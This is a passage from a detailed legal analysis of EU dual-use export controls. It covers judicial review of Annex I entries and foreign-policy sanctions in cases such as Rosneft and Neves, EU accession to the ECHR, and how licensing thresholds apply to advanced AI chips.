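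Other companies affected by an authorisation may have weaker rights. In December 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled on a case in which the Commission had allowed a German securities depository to comply with American sanctions by blocking securities belonging to the Munich branch of an Iranian bank. The Commission had acted under a regulation that protects EU companies from foreign sanctions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest for that month, the Commission did not have to send the bank its decision, because the regulation gave third parties like the bank no role in the procedure. A foreign buyer whose German supplier has lost a licence could get a similar ruling, since the Dual-Use Regulation gives buyers no role either.

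### Suing the Commission over an entry in Annex I

Suppose a German company makes equipment for producing silicon carbide fibres. The 500 series has covered this equipment since 20 November 2026, so the company now needs a licence to sell it to South Korea. The company thinks the entry is invalid because Article 17 did not allow the Commission to add it.

Article 263 TFEU lets the EU courts annul an act if the institution had no power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the treaties or other EU law, or misused its powers. The company's argument about Article 17 clearly falls within these grounds. Its case would start in the General Court, and the loser could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

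The time limit is two months. For acts published in the Official Journal, the court's rules add 14 days at the start and ten at the end. The Commission published the 2026 list on 19 November, so the company has until mid-February 2027. The deadline for the first 500-series entries passed in February 2026, but the Commission replaces the whole annex each year, which may give companies another chance to challenge them. In a 2007 case about a list of social benefits, the Court held that amending a provision reopens the time limit for that provision and for any others that form a whole with it.

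The company must also have standing, the right to bring the case. Under Article 263, a private party can challenge an act in three situations:

- the act is addressed to it;
- the act is of direct and individual concern to it;
- the act is a regulatory act that is of direct concern to it and does not entail implementing measures.

Annex I is not addressed to the company, and individual concern is very hard to prove. Under the test in *Plaumann* (1963), the act must affect the applicant because of attributes or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Being one of only a few producers of the equipment is not enough, because others could enter the market.

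The Lisbon Treaty added the last option to help companies in this position. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court defined a regulatory act as any act of general application that is not legislation. The Commission's delegated act meets this definition. The new entry also directly affects the company, which may no longer export the equipment without a licence. So the company's right to sue would depend on whether a BAFA licence counts as an implementing measure.

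The Commission would say that a national licensing decision is an implementing measure. In *T & L Sugars* (2015), the Court rejected a sugar refiner's challenge to Commission rules as inadmissible because national authorities had to issue licences and certificates under those rules, even if they did so mechanically. In 2018 the Court also rejected copper producers' challenge to a Commission act on pesticides, since the act would affect their products through national authorisations. BAFA, the German licensing authority, has much more discretion than the authorities in the sugar case, and the company can challenge its decision in Frankfurt.

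The company would reply that it is contesting the duty to apply for a licence, which applied automatically on 20 November without any act by BAFA. In *Telefónica* (2013), the Court held that judges must consider the position of the person suing and the particular subject of the case. In a 2018 case about tax benefits for church-run schools in Italy, it let a competing school sue directly because it thought it would be artificial to make the school apply for a benefit just to have a refusal to challenge. It is also somewhat artificial to make an exporter apply for a licence in order to argue that it needs none, and BAFA might grant the licence, leaving the company with no refusal to contest.

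The case law supports the Commission more than the exporter. The Italian school was outside the tax scheme, whereas BAFA would address its decision to the exporter itself. The company's argument would be stronger if it sold only to Japan under the general licence EU001, because it would have to meet the licence's conditions without any individual BAFA decision. But the entry would also harm it much less. No judgment seems to have settled the question for Annex I.

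### Contesting the same entry in a national court

The safer way to challenge the entry is in court in Frankfurt. The company can apply for a licence and contest a refusal. It can also ask BAFA to certify, or the court to declare, that it needs no licence. Other member states may not offer the same options, but EU law requires them to give a company some way to reach a court without first breaking the rules and waiting to be prosecuted.

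BAFA has to apply Annex I even if it doubts the Commission's powers, and the Frankfurt judges cannot set the entry aside either. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court of Justice held that only the EU courts can declare an EU act invalid. A national court that doubts the entry's validity must therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice, even if the national court's decision is open to appeal. If it thinks the entry is valid, it can reject the argument without a referral. So the company first has to persuade a German judge that it has a serious argument against the entry's validity.

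The two-month limit does not apply in a national court, with one exception. In a 1994 case about aid to a German textile company, the Court of Justice held that someone who could undoubtedly have sued under Article 263 cannot wait for the deadline to pass and then raise the same objection in a national court. The uncertainty about implementing measures protects the company, because it leaves doubt about whether the company could have sued directly. A cautious company would bring both cases before mid-February.

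A national court can suspend the entry for the company while it waits for the Court of Justice to answer, but only if it seriously doubts that the entry is valid and the company faces serious and irreparable harm. Judges seldom regard a lost sale as irreparable harm, because the loss is usually financial.

If the Court of Justice found the entry invalid, the Frankfurt court would have to treat it as void, and courts in other member states could do the same.

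Article 277 TFEU offers another indirect route, but only in a case already before the EU courts. A party to a case about one measure can argue that the general act on which it rests is unlawful, even after the time limit for challenging that act directly has expired. Exporters can rarely use this against Annex I because national authorities decide on licences, so there is usually no individual EU measure to challenge. A member state might use it if the Commission sued it for failing to enforce an Annex I entry.

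### What would the company have to prove?

Companies sometimes win challenges to delegated acts. In June 2026 the General Court partly annulled one that defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. The Commission had excluded the manufacture of business jets, so the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation had to report that this business did not meet the standard. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), the judges found a manifest error of assessment. The Commission had compared business jets with trains and cars instead of other passenger aircraft, and had ignored their ability to use sustainable fuel, although it had taken this into account for other large aircraft.

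The courts usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions. In September 2025 the General Court dismissed Austria's challenge to another act in the same field, which covered some nuclear and gas activities, according to the National Law Review's *General Court Upholds European Commission's Approach to Nuclear and Gas* (2025).

An exporter would find the result in *Dassault* hard to repeat. In that case, the law on sustainable activities required the Commission to assess the environmental evidence, and the judges reviewed that assessment. For the 500 series, the Commission can say that it only carried over technical limits that governments had committed to. If judges accept this, they have little Commission reasoning to check for errors. The argument about Article 17 is therefore more promising than arguing that a threshold was badly chosen.

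The company could also argue that the Commission gave inadequate reasons. In *Dassault* the General Court rejected this argument, partly because the Commission had published a detailed working document and the company had taken part in the consultation. The explanation for the 500 series is much less detailed, but if the company won only on this ground, the Commission could adopt the same entry again with better reasons.

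An exporter who won on Article 17 might not benefit for long either. The court could annul only the contested entry, leaving the rest of Annex I in place, and Germany could then put the equipment on its national control list.

### Governments, institutions and damages

Member states, Parliament and the Council do not need to prove standing to challenge a delegated act. Any government could make the company's arguments before the EU courts within the same two months, whether or not the entry affected its industry. A company that expects to fail on standing may therefore have a better chance by persuading its government to sue. But every government accepted the commitments behind the 500 series, so a government that sued would be challenging a control it had promised to support.

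The company might also claim compensation from the EU under Article 340 TFEU. It has five years to do so and does not need standing under Article 263. It must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that is meant to protect individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two.

A 1992 judgment makes it difficult to win damages on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers. The Court had already declared a Commission rule on customs relief for returned goods invalid for that reason, and the importer, Vreugdenhil, then claimed damages. The Court refused because the division of powers between the institutions exists to keep them in balance, not to protect individuals. A company that proved the Commission had gone beyond Article 17 would face the same objection, so it would also need to prove another breach, for example of its right to property.

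If a national licensing office is at fault, the exporter can seek damages from the office's member state. EU law requires the state to pay for a sufficiently serious breach, but an office with wide discretion rarely commits one.

### Why do exporters rarely sue?

In 2013 Hindelang counted roughly two dozen reported German rulings on exports since 1990, including arms cases, or about one a year. In 2018 Hohmann estimated that exporters brought five to ten or more lawsuits a year against BAFA decisions. Both figures can be right, because many cases end without a published judgment.

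This is partly because there are few refusals to contest. In 2009 BAFA granted 6,874 dual-use licences and refused 43 applications, and companies can withdraw an application that looks likely to be refused.

Exporters have good reasons not to sue. Hohmann says that the Frankfurt court could take up to two years to give a first response, and that a case could last seven years or more if it went through all three levels of courts. By then the customer has usually bought elsewhere. Some companies also fear damaging their relations with BAFA, which will decide their next application.

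The lack of cases makes it harder for later exporters to predict what a court will do. Nearly all German cases start in Frankfurt, so there are few conflicting rulings for higher courts to resolve. Hindelang suggests that the law might require BAFA to publish anonymised decisions. Hohmann wants a specialised chamber with enough judges, and would let trade associations sue for companies that do not want to do so themselves. A faster court would probably help most, because even an anonymous exporter gains little from a judgment that arrives years after the sale has fallen through.

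Opponents of exports have also gone to court. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against licences for arms exports to Israel as inadmissible (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Genehmigungen für die Ausfuhr von Rüstungsgütern nach Israel*, 2026). Eunews (2026) reported in July that judges in Brussels had asked the Court of Justice about dual-use goods in transit to Israel and requested a fast-track procedure. The Regulation lets states stop such goods in transit because of links to weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo, but does not mention genocide or breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

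## What can courts review when the foreign-policy basis is used?

Unlike the controls in Annex I, the ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia starts with a foreign-policy decision, and the treaties exclude most foreign policy from the courts' jurisdiction. Since 2017 the Court of Justice has interpreted that exclusion more and more narrowly. A company can now get a ruling on almost any EU trade sanction, although judges rarely question the Council's choice to impose one.

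### The exclusion and its exceptions

Article 24(1) TEU provides that the Court "shall not have jurisdiction with respect to these provisions", meaning the treaty's chapter on the common foreign and security policy. Article 275 TFEU extends the exclusion to acts the Council adopts under that chapter. The exclusion dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. According to *General Principles and Fundamental Rights Review*, an article on the recent case law, governments feared that the Court would drive integration in foreign policy as it had in the internal market. The Lisbon Treaty merged foreign policy into the EU's general legal framework but kept the exclusion.

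The treaties make two exceptions. The Court can check whether the Council has respected Article 40 TEU, which stops foreign policy and other EU policies from encroaching on each other. It can also review foreign-policy decisions that impose sanctions on people or legal entities such as companies.

A ban on exporting certain goods to a whole country does not target particular persons, so the exception for sanctions on persons does not cover it. Such a ban usually comes before the courts through the regulation that the Council adopts under Article 215 TFEU to implement it. The exclusion does not apply to that regulation, so the courts can review it like any other EU act.

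### *Rosneft*: a question from London

In 2014 the EU restricted the access of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, to loans and capital markets, and required an authorisation to export certain equipment for deep-water, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects in Russia. National authorities handled applications under the rules of the dual-use regulation then in force, but they had to refuse if the equipment was for such a project, except for earlier contracts and emergencies. The Court of Justice described these terms in *PJSC Rosneft Oil Company v Her Majesty's Treasury and Others* (2017).

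Rosneft challenged both the EU sanctions on Russia and the British rules that implemented them. In February 2015 the High Court in London referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, according to Monckton Chambers' *EU Court of Justice rejects Rosneft’s challenge to EU’s Russian Sanctions*.

Article 275 allows the Court to review sanctions on persons in proceedings brought under the conditions of Article 263, which governs direct actions in the EU courts. Article 275 does not mention questions from national courts. EU Law Analysis (2017) set out the argument that the Court could therefore hear only direct actions.

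The Court rejected this narrow reading. It relied on Article 19 TEU, which gives it the general task of ensuring that the law is observed, including through preliminary rulings. It reasoned that an exception to that task must be read narrowly, that people affected by sanctions need effective protection, and that EU law must apply uniformly. But it held that a national court can question the validity of a foreign-policy decision only under Article 40 or where the decision imposes sanctions on persons.

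The Court could review the financial restrictions in the foreign-policy decision because they named Rosneft. It could not review the decision's restrictions on oil equipment, because they applied to exports to anyone in Russia, but it could review the same restrictions in the regulation. It upheld the sanctions.

The Court also considered whether the decision was so detailed that it left the Commission and the High Representative nothing to propose in the regulation. It held that a detailed decision did not violate Article 40 when the subject was technical. The Council can therefore set the full terms of a trade ban in the decision, and the regulation can repeat them.

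### *Bank Refah*: can a sanctioned company claim damages?

The Council froze the funds of Bank Refah Kargaran, an Iranian bank, in 2010 because it suspected the bank of supporting Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 the General Court annulled the measure because the Council had given inadequate reasons. The bank then claimed compensation. The General Court held that it could not hear the part of the claim that concerned the foreign-policy decisions, since Article 275 provides only for review of their legality.

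In 2020 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the exception for sanctions on persons also covers claims for damages. A foreign-policy decision can contain measures that its regulation does not, such as travel bans. On the General Court's reading, a person could have had an unlawful travel ban annulled but could not have recovered the loss it caused.

The bank still lost, because a failure to give adequate reasons does not by itself make the EU liable. As with a challenge to Annex I, a company can show that a measure is unlawful and still receive no compensation.

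### *Neves*: radio sets for India

Neves 77 Solutions, a Romanian aeronautics company, brokered the sale of 32 radio sets by a Ukrainian company, SFTE Spetstechnoexport, to a buyer in India. According to the Court of Justice's *Restrictive measures against Russia* (2024), Russian factories had made 20 of them. In the summer of 2019 the Romanian authorities told Neves that the deal fell under the ban on brokering military equipment in the EU's sanctions on Russia. Neves disagreed, and shortly afterwards it received almost €3 million from the Ukrainian company.

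Romania's tax authority fined Neves 30,000 lei, about €6,000, and confiscated the whole payment, which was roughly 500 times the fine. Neves went to court, arguing that the ban did not cover its deal and that, even if it did, taking the whole payment violated its right to property. It lost at first instance. On appeal, the Regional Court of Bucharest asked the Court of Justice whether the ban applied to goods that had never entered a member state, and whether EU law allowed Romania to confiscate the entire proceeds automatically.

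The radio sets counted as military equipment, so the Dual-Use Regulation did not apply, but the same legal problem could arise with any export ban. The Council had left this ban out of Regulation 833/2014, so it appeared only in the foreign-policy decision. The omission was deliberate, according to Breitler (2025) in *Navigating the Labyrinth of Jurisdiction in Restrictive Measures Cases*. The Court therefore had no regulation to interpret. Because the ban covered everyone, the exception that lets the Court review sanctions on persons did not apply either. Romania, the Netherlands and the Council all argued that the Court had no jurisdiction.

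Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed a compromise in which the Court would decide whether the confiscation respected the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but leave national courts to interpret "brokering services", even if they reached different answers. She reasoned that interpreting an unclear rule means choosing between possible policies, a choice the treaties leave to the Council.

Breitler, who was professionally involved in the proceedings, explains why this would not have worked. The Charter binds a member state only when it is implementing EU law. If the ban did not cover the deal, Romania was not implementing EU law when it punished Neves, and the Charter did not apply. The Court therefore had to interpret the ban before it could decide whether the penalty was lawful.

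In its judgment of 10 September 2024, the Grand Chamber accepted jurisdiction over all the questions. Under Article 215(1), the Council "shall adopt the necessary measures" when a foreign-policy decision cuts economic relations with a country, so the Court reasoned that the Council had to adopt a regulation. A regulation would have allowed the Court to interpret the ban, and the Council could not remove that power by failing to adopt one. The Court based this on Article 40, which protects the institutions' procedures and powers outside foreign policy.

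The Court then ruled against Neves on the substance. The ban applied even though the radio sets had never entered the EU, because otherwise traders could avoid it by choosing another route. Confiscating the full proceeds limited the company's right to property, but was a proportionate way to make the ban effective. The Bucharest court still had to check that the Romanian rules had been in force at the time and were clear and foreseeable.

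Confiscation of the proceeds can cost a company far more than its profit, since it also loses whatever it spent on the deal. Under *Leifer*, a court would normally weigh an exporter's good faith when assessing a penalty, but Neves had a weak claim to good faith after the authorities had warned it.

The judgment also affects arms embargoes, which governments had left to national law because they assumed the arms trade was outside the EU's ordinary powers. The Court held that trade in the equipment and services covered by the ban falls under the articles on trade and the internal market. Breitler concludes that the Council must now put general arms embargoes into regulations. The ruling also supports Vroege's view that part of arms export control belongs to trade policy.

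But it remains unclear what entitled Romania to punish Neves if trade in these goods is an exclusive EU power and the EU had not adopted the necessary regulation. Breitler doubts that Romania had the power. The treaties let a member state act in an exclusive field when it is implementing an EU act, and Article 29 TEU obliges states to bring their policies into line with foreign-policy decisions. However, the regulation is supposed to make sanctions uniform, which 27 national versions would not do. Another company in the same position could argue that the state lacked the power to punish it, an argument that follows directly from *Werner*.

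### *KS and KD*: political and strategic choices

On the same day, the Grand Chamber decided a case brought by KS and KD, whose relatives were killed or disappeared in Kosovo after the 1999 NATO intervention. Eulex Kosovo, an EU mission that operated there under the foreign-policy chapter, was responsible for investigating such crimes. Its human rights panel found that the mission had violated the right to life and the prohibition of torture, among other rights. The mission only partly followed the panel's recommendations, and KS and KD sued the EU for damages.

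They had already lost in the British courts. The High Court in London held, among other things, that it could not apply the EU's foreign-policy rules because Britain had never made them part of its own law. The General Court then dismissed their claim too, because it concerned neither Article 40 nor sanctions.

Advocate General Ćapeta thought the EU courts should always be able to review violations of fundamental rights, because a violation "cannot be a policy choice". The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that fundamental rights cannot give it jurisdiction that the treaties exclude. Under its test, a court first checks whether either of the two written exceptions applies. If neither does, it asks whether the act is directly related to the "political or strategic choices" that EU bodies make in foreign policy. If it is, the court has no jurisdiction. Otherwise, the court can review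 or interpret the act.

The courts had dealt with the routine work of foreign policy before. *The Scope of Jurisdiction of the CJEU*, another article on these judgments, cites a case about how Eulex awarded a contract and another about staff whom governments had seconded to a police mission in Bosnia. The Court had heard both because they concerned ordinary budget and staff rules.

The victory did not help KS and KD. In September 2025 the General Court dismissed their claim again, as manifestly inadmissible. It held that the failures were matters of day-to-day management, for which Eulex was responsible, but the two had sued the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. A claimant who shows that a failure was routine rather than political may therefore also show that the institutions in Brussels were not responsible for it.

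The test will seldom help an exporter, because deciding whether to stop sales to a country is plainly a political choice. The test might matter for the criteria in the Common Position on arms exports, which is a foreign-policy act but not a sanction, so the reasoning in *Neves* does not obviously cover it. The Dual-Use Regulation refers to the same criteria, so if a dispute over the German milling machine depended on one of them, the Court could probably interpret it as part of the Regulation, much as Koutrakos suggested for the 1994 criteria. In a case about tanks, the Court would have to decide whether the meaning of a criterion is itself a political choice, and the answer is much less certain.

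### Bans on goods and listed companies

For a company affected by sanctions, the scope and intensity of review depend on whether the measure covers a type of goods or names the company:

| | Ban on a type of goods | Sanction on a named company |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-policy decision | Courts can check compliance with Article 40 and interpret a ban that should be in a regulation | Courts can review its legality and award damages |
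| Regulation under Article 215 | Courts can review and interpret it | Courts can review and interpret it |
| How closely judges look | The Council has wide discretion | The Council must prove the facts behind the listing |

An exporter that wants to contest the ban on dual-use sales to Russia should therefore challenge Regulation 833/2014. This case may be easier to bring than one over an Annex I entry, because the ban applies without any decision from a licensing office. It would still be hard to win, because the choice of goods and countries is political, and judges will annul a ban as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

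EU courts do examine whether a ban violates fundamental rights. Since October 2022 the same regulation has prohibited EU lawyers from giving some kinds of legal advice to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Several bar associations sued, and in October 2024 the General Court upheld the ban. It held that the Charter's right to legal advice protects advice connected with legal proceedings, which the ban allows, but not purely commercial advice. The bar associations' appeal is still pending. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard it on 14 July 2026, according to the European Law Blog's *Sanctions, Lawyers, and the Limits of Article 47 CFREU*.

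Persuading a court to read a ban narrowly is often more realistic than having it annulled. In *Jemerak*, the Court held that a German notary who authenticates the sale of a Russian company's property is not giving legal advice, so the ban on such advice does not apply. An exporter could similarly argue that the wording of a trade ban does not cover its product or service.

A company that the Council has named can get a fuller court review. In June 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on the listing of the National Settlement Depository, which keeps the central records of securities in Russia. The Council had frozen the company's assets in 2022 for supporting the Russian government. The Court held that the Council must produce specific, precise and consistent evidence of a sufficient link between the company and the government. EU judges check the facts in full, but one sound reason is enough to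 uphold a listing. The Court did not require more proof because the Council has to act quickly and sanctions are temporary and reversible.

The Court ruled against NSD, accepting that support can include services that help the Russian government obtain resources, even if the government receives no money directly. On proportionality, it asked only whether targeting such companies was manifestly inappropriate. Even so, its review of the facts was stricter than the Frankfurt court's review of BAFA's claim about growing trade with Pakistan.

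Some measures combine the individual and general types, such as the export restrictions on the companies listed in Annex IV of the Russia regulation. Breitler describes recent rulings in which the General Court treated the same provision as individual or general depending on who was suing. A listed company could then challenge both the foreign-policy decision and the regulation, whereas its German supplier could challenge only the regulation. Breitler objects that the treaty refers to the kind of measure, not to who is suing. The approach in effect brings the strict *Plaumann* test of individual concern into the question of jurisdiction. Being unable to challenge the decision may not matter much to the supplier in practice, since the regulation is what prohibits its sale.

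### Did the Court go too far or not far enough?

Critics who think the Court has gone too far point to the text of the treaties. Article 275 refers to direct actions, yet the Court added preliminary rulings and damages. Neither article mentions political or strategic choices. Koutrakos, whose work on the 1994 regime favoured more judicial review, argued in 2018 that closer integration of foreign policy might be desirable but governments should achieve it by amending the treaties. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond the Letter of the Treaties* (2024) also calls for reform, because the present wording does not allow the Court to bring foreign policy fully under its control.

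The objection is weaker against *Neves* than against *KS and KD*. In *Neves* the Court could rely on a written exception and on the Council's duty to adopt a regulation. If it had declined the case, the Council could have prevented the Court from reviewing any trade ban by leaving the ban out of a regulation. In *KS and KD* the Court had to create a test that the treaties do not contain, although its earlier judgments pointed in that direction.

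Some supporters of the result in *Neves* doubt the reasoning. Breitler notes that the Court relied on precedents in which member states had taken a decision that belonged to the EU. In *Neves*, by contrast, the Council was the right body to act but had not finished the job. He would have preferred the Court to say what belongs in a foreign-policy decision and what belongs in the regulation, instead of accepting two nearly identical texts. That would also have made the Commission's right to propose the regulation more than a formality.

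Other critics think the Court left too many gaps. *General Principles and Fundamental Rights Review* calls the position of KS and KD a "legal blackhole" because neither the British nor the EU courts gave them a remedy. It argues that the Court should have based its jurisdiction on the rule of law and fundamental rights, and that it should abandon the concept of "political and strategic choices". The Court's test lets a government defend a violation of rights by presenting it as part of a strategy.

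The remaining gaps in the review of trade sanctions are small. The Court has not yet said whether a national court can ask it to interpret, rather than annul, a personal sanction that appears only in a foreign-policy decision. Breitler expects the Court to say yes. In *Rosneft*, Advocate General Melchior Wathelet had already reasoned that a court with the greater power to review a decision must have the lesser power to interpret it. A general sanction that fell wholly outside the EU's ordinary powers could still escape review, but after *Neves* it is hard to think of a trade ban that would fall outside them.

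### Joining the European Convention on Human Rights

The limits of the Court's jurisdiction have also helped keep the EU out of the European Convention on Human Rights, which all its member states have joined. The Lisbon Treaty obliges the EU to accede, but in December 2014 the Court of Justice rejected the draft accession agreement in Opinion 2/13. One reason was that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg could have reviewed foreign-policy acts that the Court of Justice could not.

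In 2023, negotiators agreed on a revised draft that dealt with most of the other objections. The EU promised to solve the foreign-policy problem internally. According to *Between lights and shadows*, the Council of Europe's human rights committee said it would return to the draft once it heard the EU's solution.

After the two judgments of September 2024, the Commission asked the Court for a new opinion (Opinion 1/25). The member states' ambassadors had the request on their agenda in February 2026 (the Austrian Parliament's *Opinion procedure before the Court of Justice (1/25)* (2026)). The Court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

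Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court should again reject the agreement on EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, because the treaty rules on foreign policy have not changed since 2014. He is right that the text is the same, and *KS and KD* confirms that political choices remain outside the Court's control. But the Court said in 2014 that it had not yet had the opportunity to define the limits of its jurisdiction, and it has since defined much of them. In *KS and KD* it also argued that excluding political choices from review can be justified under the Convention. If the European Court of Human Rights also declined to review such choices, the conflict the Court of Justice feared would rarely arise.

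EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights would matter to exporters. A company in Neves's position can already complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but only against Romania. Under the draft accession agreement, the EU could join the case as a party if the complaint called EU law into question, and the Court of Justice could first rule on what the sanction means. It could hardly do that without the power to interpret the sanction, so Breitler thinks *Neves* may one day be seen as the case that saved accession.

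## How do the rules apply to advanced AI chips?

Controls on advanced AI chips have come through several of the EU's legal routes in just over two years. Finland put the chips on its national control list in September 2024. The Commission added them to Annex I in November 2025 and expanded the control in November 2026, and both changes widened the existing ban on dual-use exports to Russia. American companies design most of these chips and factories in Taiwan make them, so the EU controls mainly affect businesses that resell chips, build them into servers or move them between data centres.

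### From Finland's list to Annex I

Entry 3A901.c of the Finnish list covers chips that meet two conditions, according to Aalto University's *National control list*, an unofficial English translation. The chip must have a Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. It must also be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting its links to volatile memory.

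Link speed matters because AI companies train large models on thousands of chips working together, and slow links limit the speed of the whole system. The United States used the same pair of conditions, with a lower TPP limit of 4,800, in its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made versions for China with slower links, and in October 2023 the US government dropped the link condition.

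The EU entry, 3A501.a.16, resembles the later American version. The European Commission's 2025 list covers any chip whose digital processing units reach a TPP of 6,000, however fast its links are. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China, would probably have fallen outside the Finnish entry, but it needs a licence under the EU one.

The Finnish entry is broader in another way, because it also counts analogue computing units, which work with continuous signals instead of digits. Finland has kept it alongside the EU entry. In *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025), Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs tells exporters to use the EU number for any chip that the EU entry covers, and the Finnish number only if the Finnish entry alone applies.

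According to the National Law Review, the 2026 update extended Annex I to less powerful chips, with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000, if they have a performance density of at least 5.92 and are designed for data centres. American rules introduced the same thresholds of 1,600 and 5.92 in October 2023, alongside a general TPP limit of 4,800. The EU update also covers masks, which carry a chip's circuit pattern, if they are designed for one of these chips.

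### Which chips need a licence?

The technical notes in Annex I define TPP with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The bit length is the size of the numbers that it multiplies. Data sheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. An exporter can therefore normally multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

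If a chip reaches different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The exporter must also calculate TPP from the chip's speed on dense calculations. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse ones, in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its logic circuits. Only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, count towards the area. Without a density test, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by linking many smaller chips into an equally powerful system.

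Nvidia has published the speed and die size of its H100 and A100. The speed below for the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, comes from industry reports.

| | H100 (server module) | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense speed at 16 bits, in trillions of operations per second | 989.5 | 312 | 148 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 15,832 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
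| Performance density | 19.4 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| In Annex I? | Since 15 November 2025 | Since 20 November 2026 | No |

The H100 is far above the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 H100 chips have a combined TPP of 12 million, which also comes to roughly 16,000 each.

The A100 was not listed until the 2026 update because its TPP is calculated from its speed on dense calculations, which gives only 4,992. Nvidia advertises 624 trillion operations per second for sparse calculations, which would give a TPP of 9,984, enough to list the chip in 2025. The A100's performance density is only 2% above the new limit, so it would still not be listed if Nvidia had spread the same performance over a die larger than 843 mm².

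An exporter who relied on the worked example in the 2025 list could have concluded that the A100 needed a licence a year before it did. In the example, the European Commission gives two ways to reach a TPP of 6,000, which are 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is correct, but the 16-bit figure should be 375 trillion, because 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The American rules use 300 in their example, where the limit is 4,800, so the drafters probably adapted the American text and updated only one of the two numbers. A court would presumably apply the formula and ignore the example, but a customs officer or a small reseller might not check the arithmetic.

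The H20 has the same die as the H100 but only about 15% of its computing power, so its performance density is low. Nvidia designed it to stay just under the American limits of 2023. The H20 would need an EU licence if it had the same performance on a die of 400 mm² or less.

The data-centre condition keeps many consumer products off the list. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and a density of about 8.7, so it meets both numerical limits. It is unlisted because Nvidia designed it for gamers, although a buyer can install thousands in a data centre. The condition applies only to the band added in 2026, and the text of the 2025 entry covers gaming chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more.

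Unlisted chips can still need a licence under the catch-all control for military uses if they are going to a country under an arms embargo. It is debatable whether China counts as such a country. The Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration that national leaders made in 1989.

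### Chips designed and made outside the EU

Nvidia needs no EU licence to sell H100s to an Indian company and ship them from Taiwan, because nothing leaves the EU. Once a chip has entered the EU, however, sending it out again is an export, whoever designed it. A Dutch distributor that resells H100s to an Indian university needs a Dutch licence. A German cloud company also needs a licence to move its own chips from Frankfurt to its data centre in Malaysia, even though it sells nothing.

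Annex I covers used goods as well as new ones. This may matter most for the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020 and many data centres have reason to replace. An operator would not have needed an ordinary export licence to sell its old A100s to a dealer in Dubai in October 2026, but would have needed one a month later.

The controls can also apply to products that contain a listed chip. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain one, so a server with a single H100 needs a licence. For other products, such as industrial robots, a general rule in Annex I requires the exporter to consider whether the chip is the "principal element", taking into account its quantity, value and technological know-how, and whether someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose.

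The list also covers related technology. If a French company designs an AI server and emails the production drawings to a manufacturer in Taiwan, it has exported controlled technology. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. For European companies that design hardware but do not make it, the controls on technology may be a bigger burden than the controls on finished machines.

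EU law also covers some deals in which the chips never enter the EU. Under the Regulation, brokering means arranging a sale of dual-use items between two non-EU countries, or buying or selling such items in one non-EU country for transfer to another. An Irish dealer who arranges the sale of H100s from Singapore to Kazakhstan is a broker. The dealer needs a licence only if the authority has said that the chips are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or one of the military uses in the catch-all control. A broker who knows of such a use must report it. Companies that only transport, finance or insure the deal are not brokers.

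The EU has much less control over a chip after a lawful export. An Indian buyer, for example, does not need EU permission to resell it. The buyer may have promised in an end-use statement not to do so, and the licensing office can refuse future sales if the buyer breaks that promise. American law, by contrast, applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to some transfers within a country. A European company that sells Nvidia chips abroad may therefore need licences from both its own government and the United States.

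A company can normally use the general licence EU001 to send listed chips to close partners, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, without an individual licence. EU001 excludes some Annex I entries but none of the 500 series, according to the National Law Review. It does not cover exports to a free zone or free warehouse in these countries, where the chips could easily be moved on to another country.

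Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Israel all matter to the chip industry, but none of them is on the EU001 list. Even returning a faulty H100 to Taiwan for repair normally needs a licence, unless the exporter's member state has a national general licence that covers it.

### Is renting computing power an export?

A customer can use a chip without owning it. An AI company in Shanghai can rent time on H100s in a French data centre, send its data and code there, train a model and download the result while the chips stay in France.

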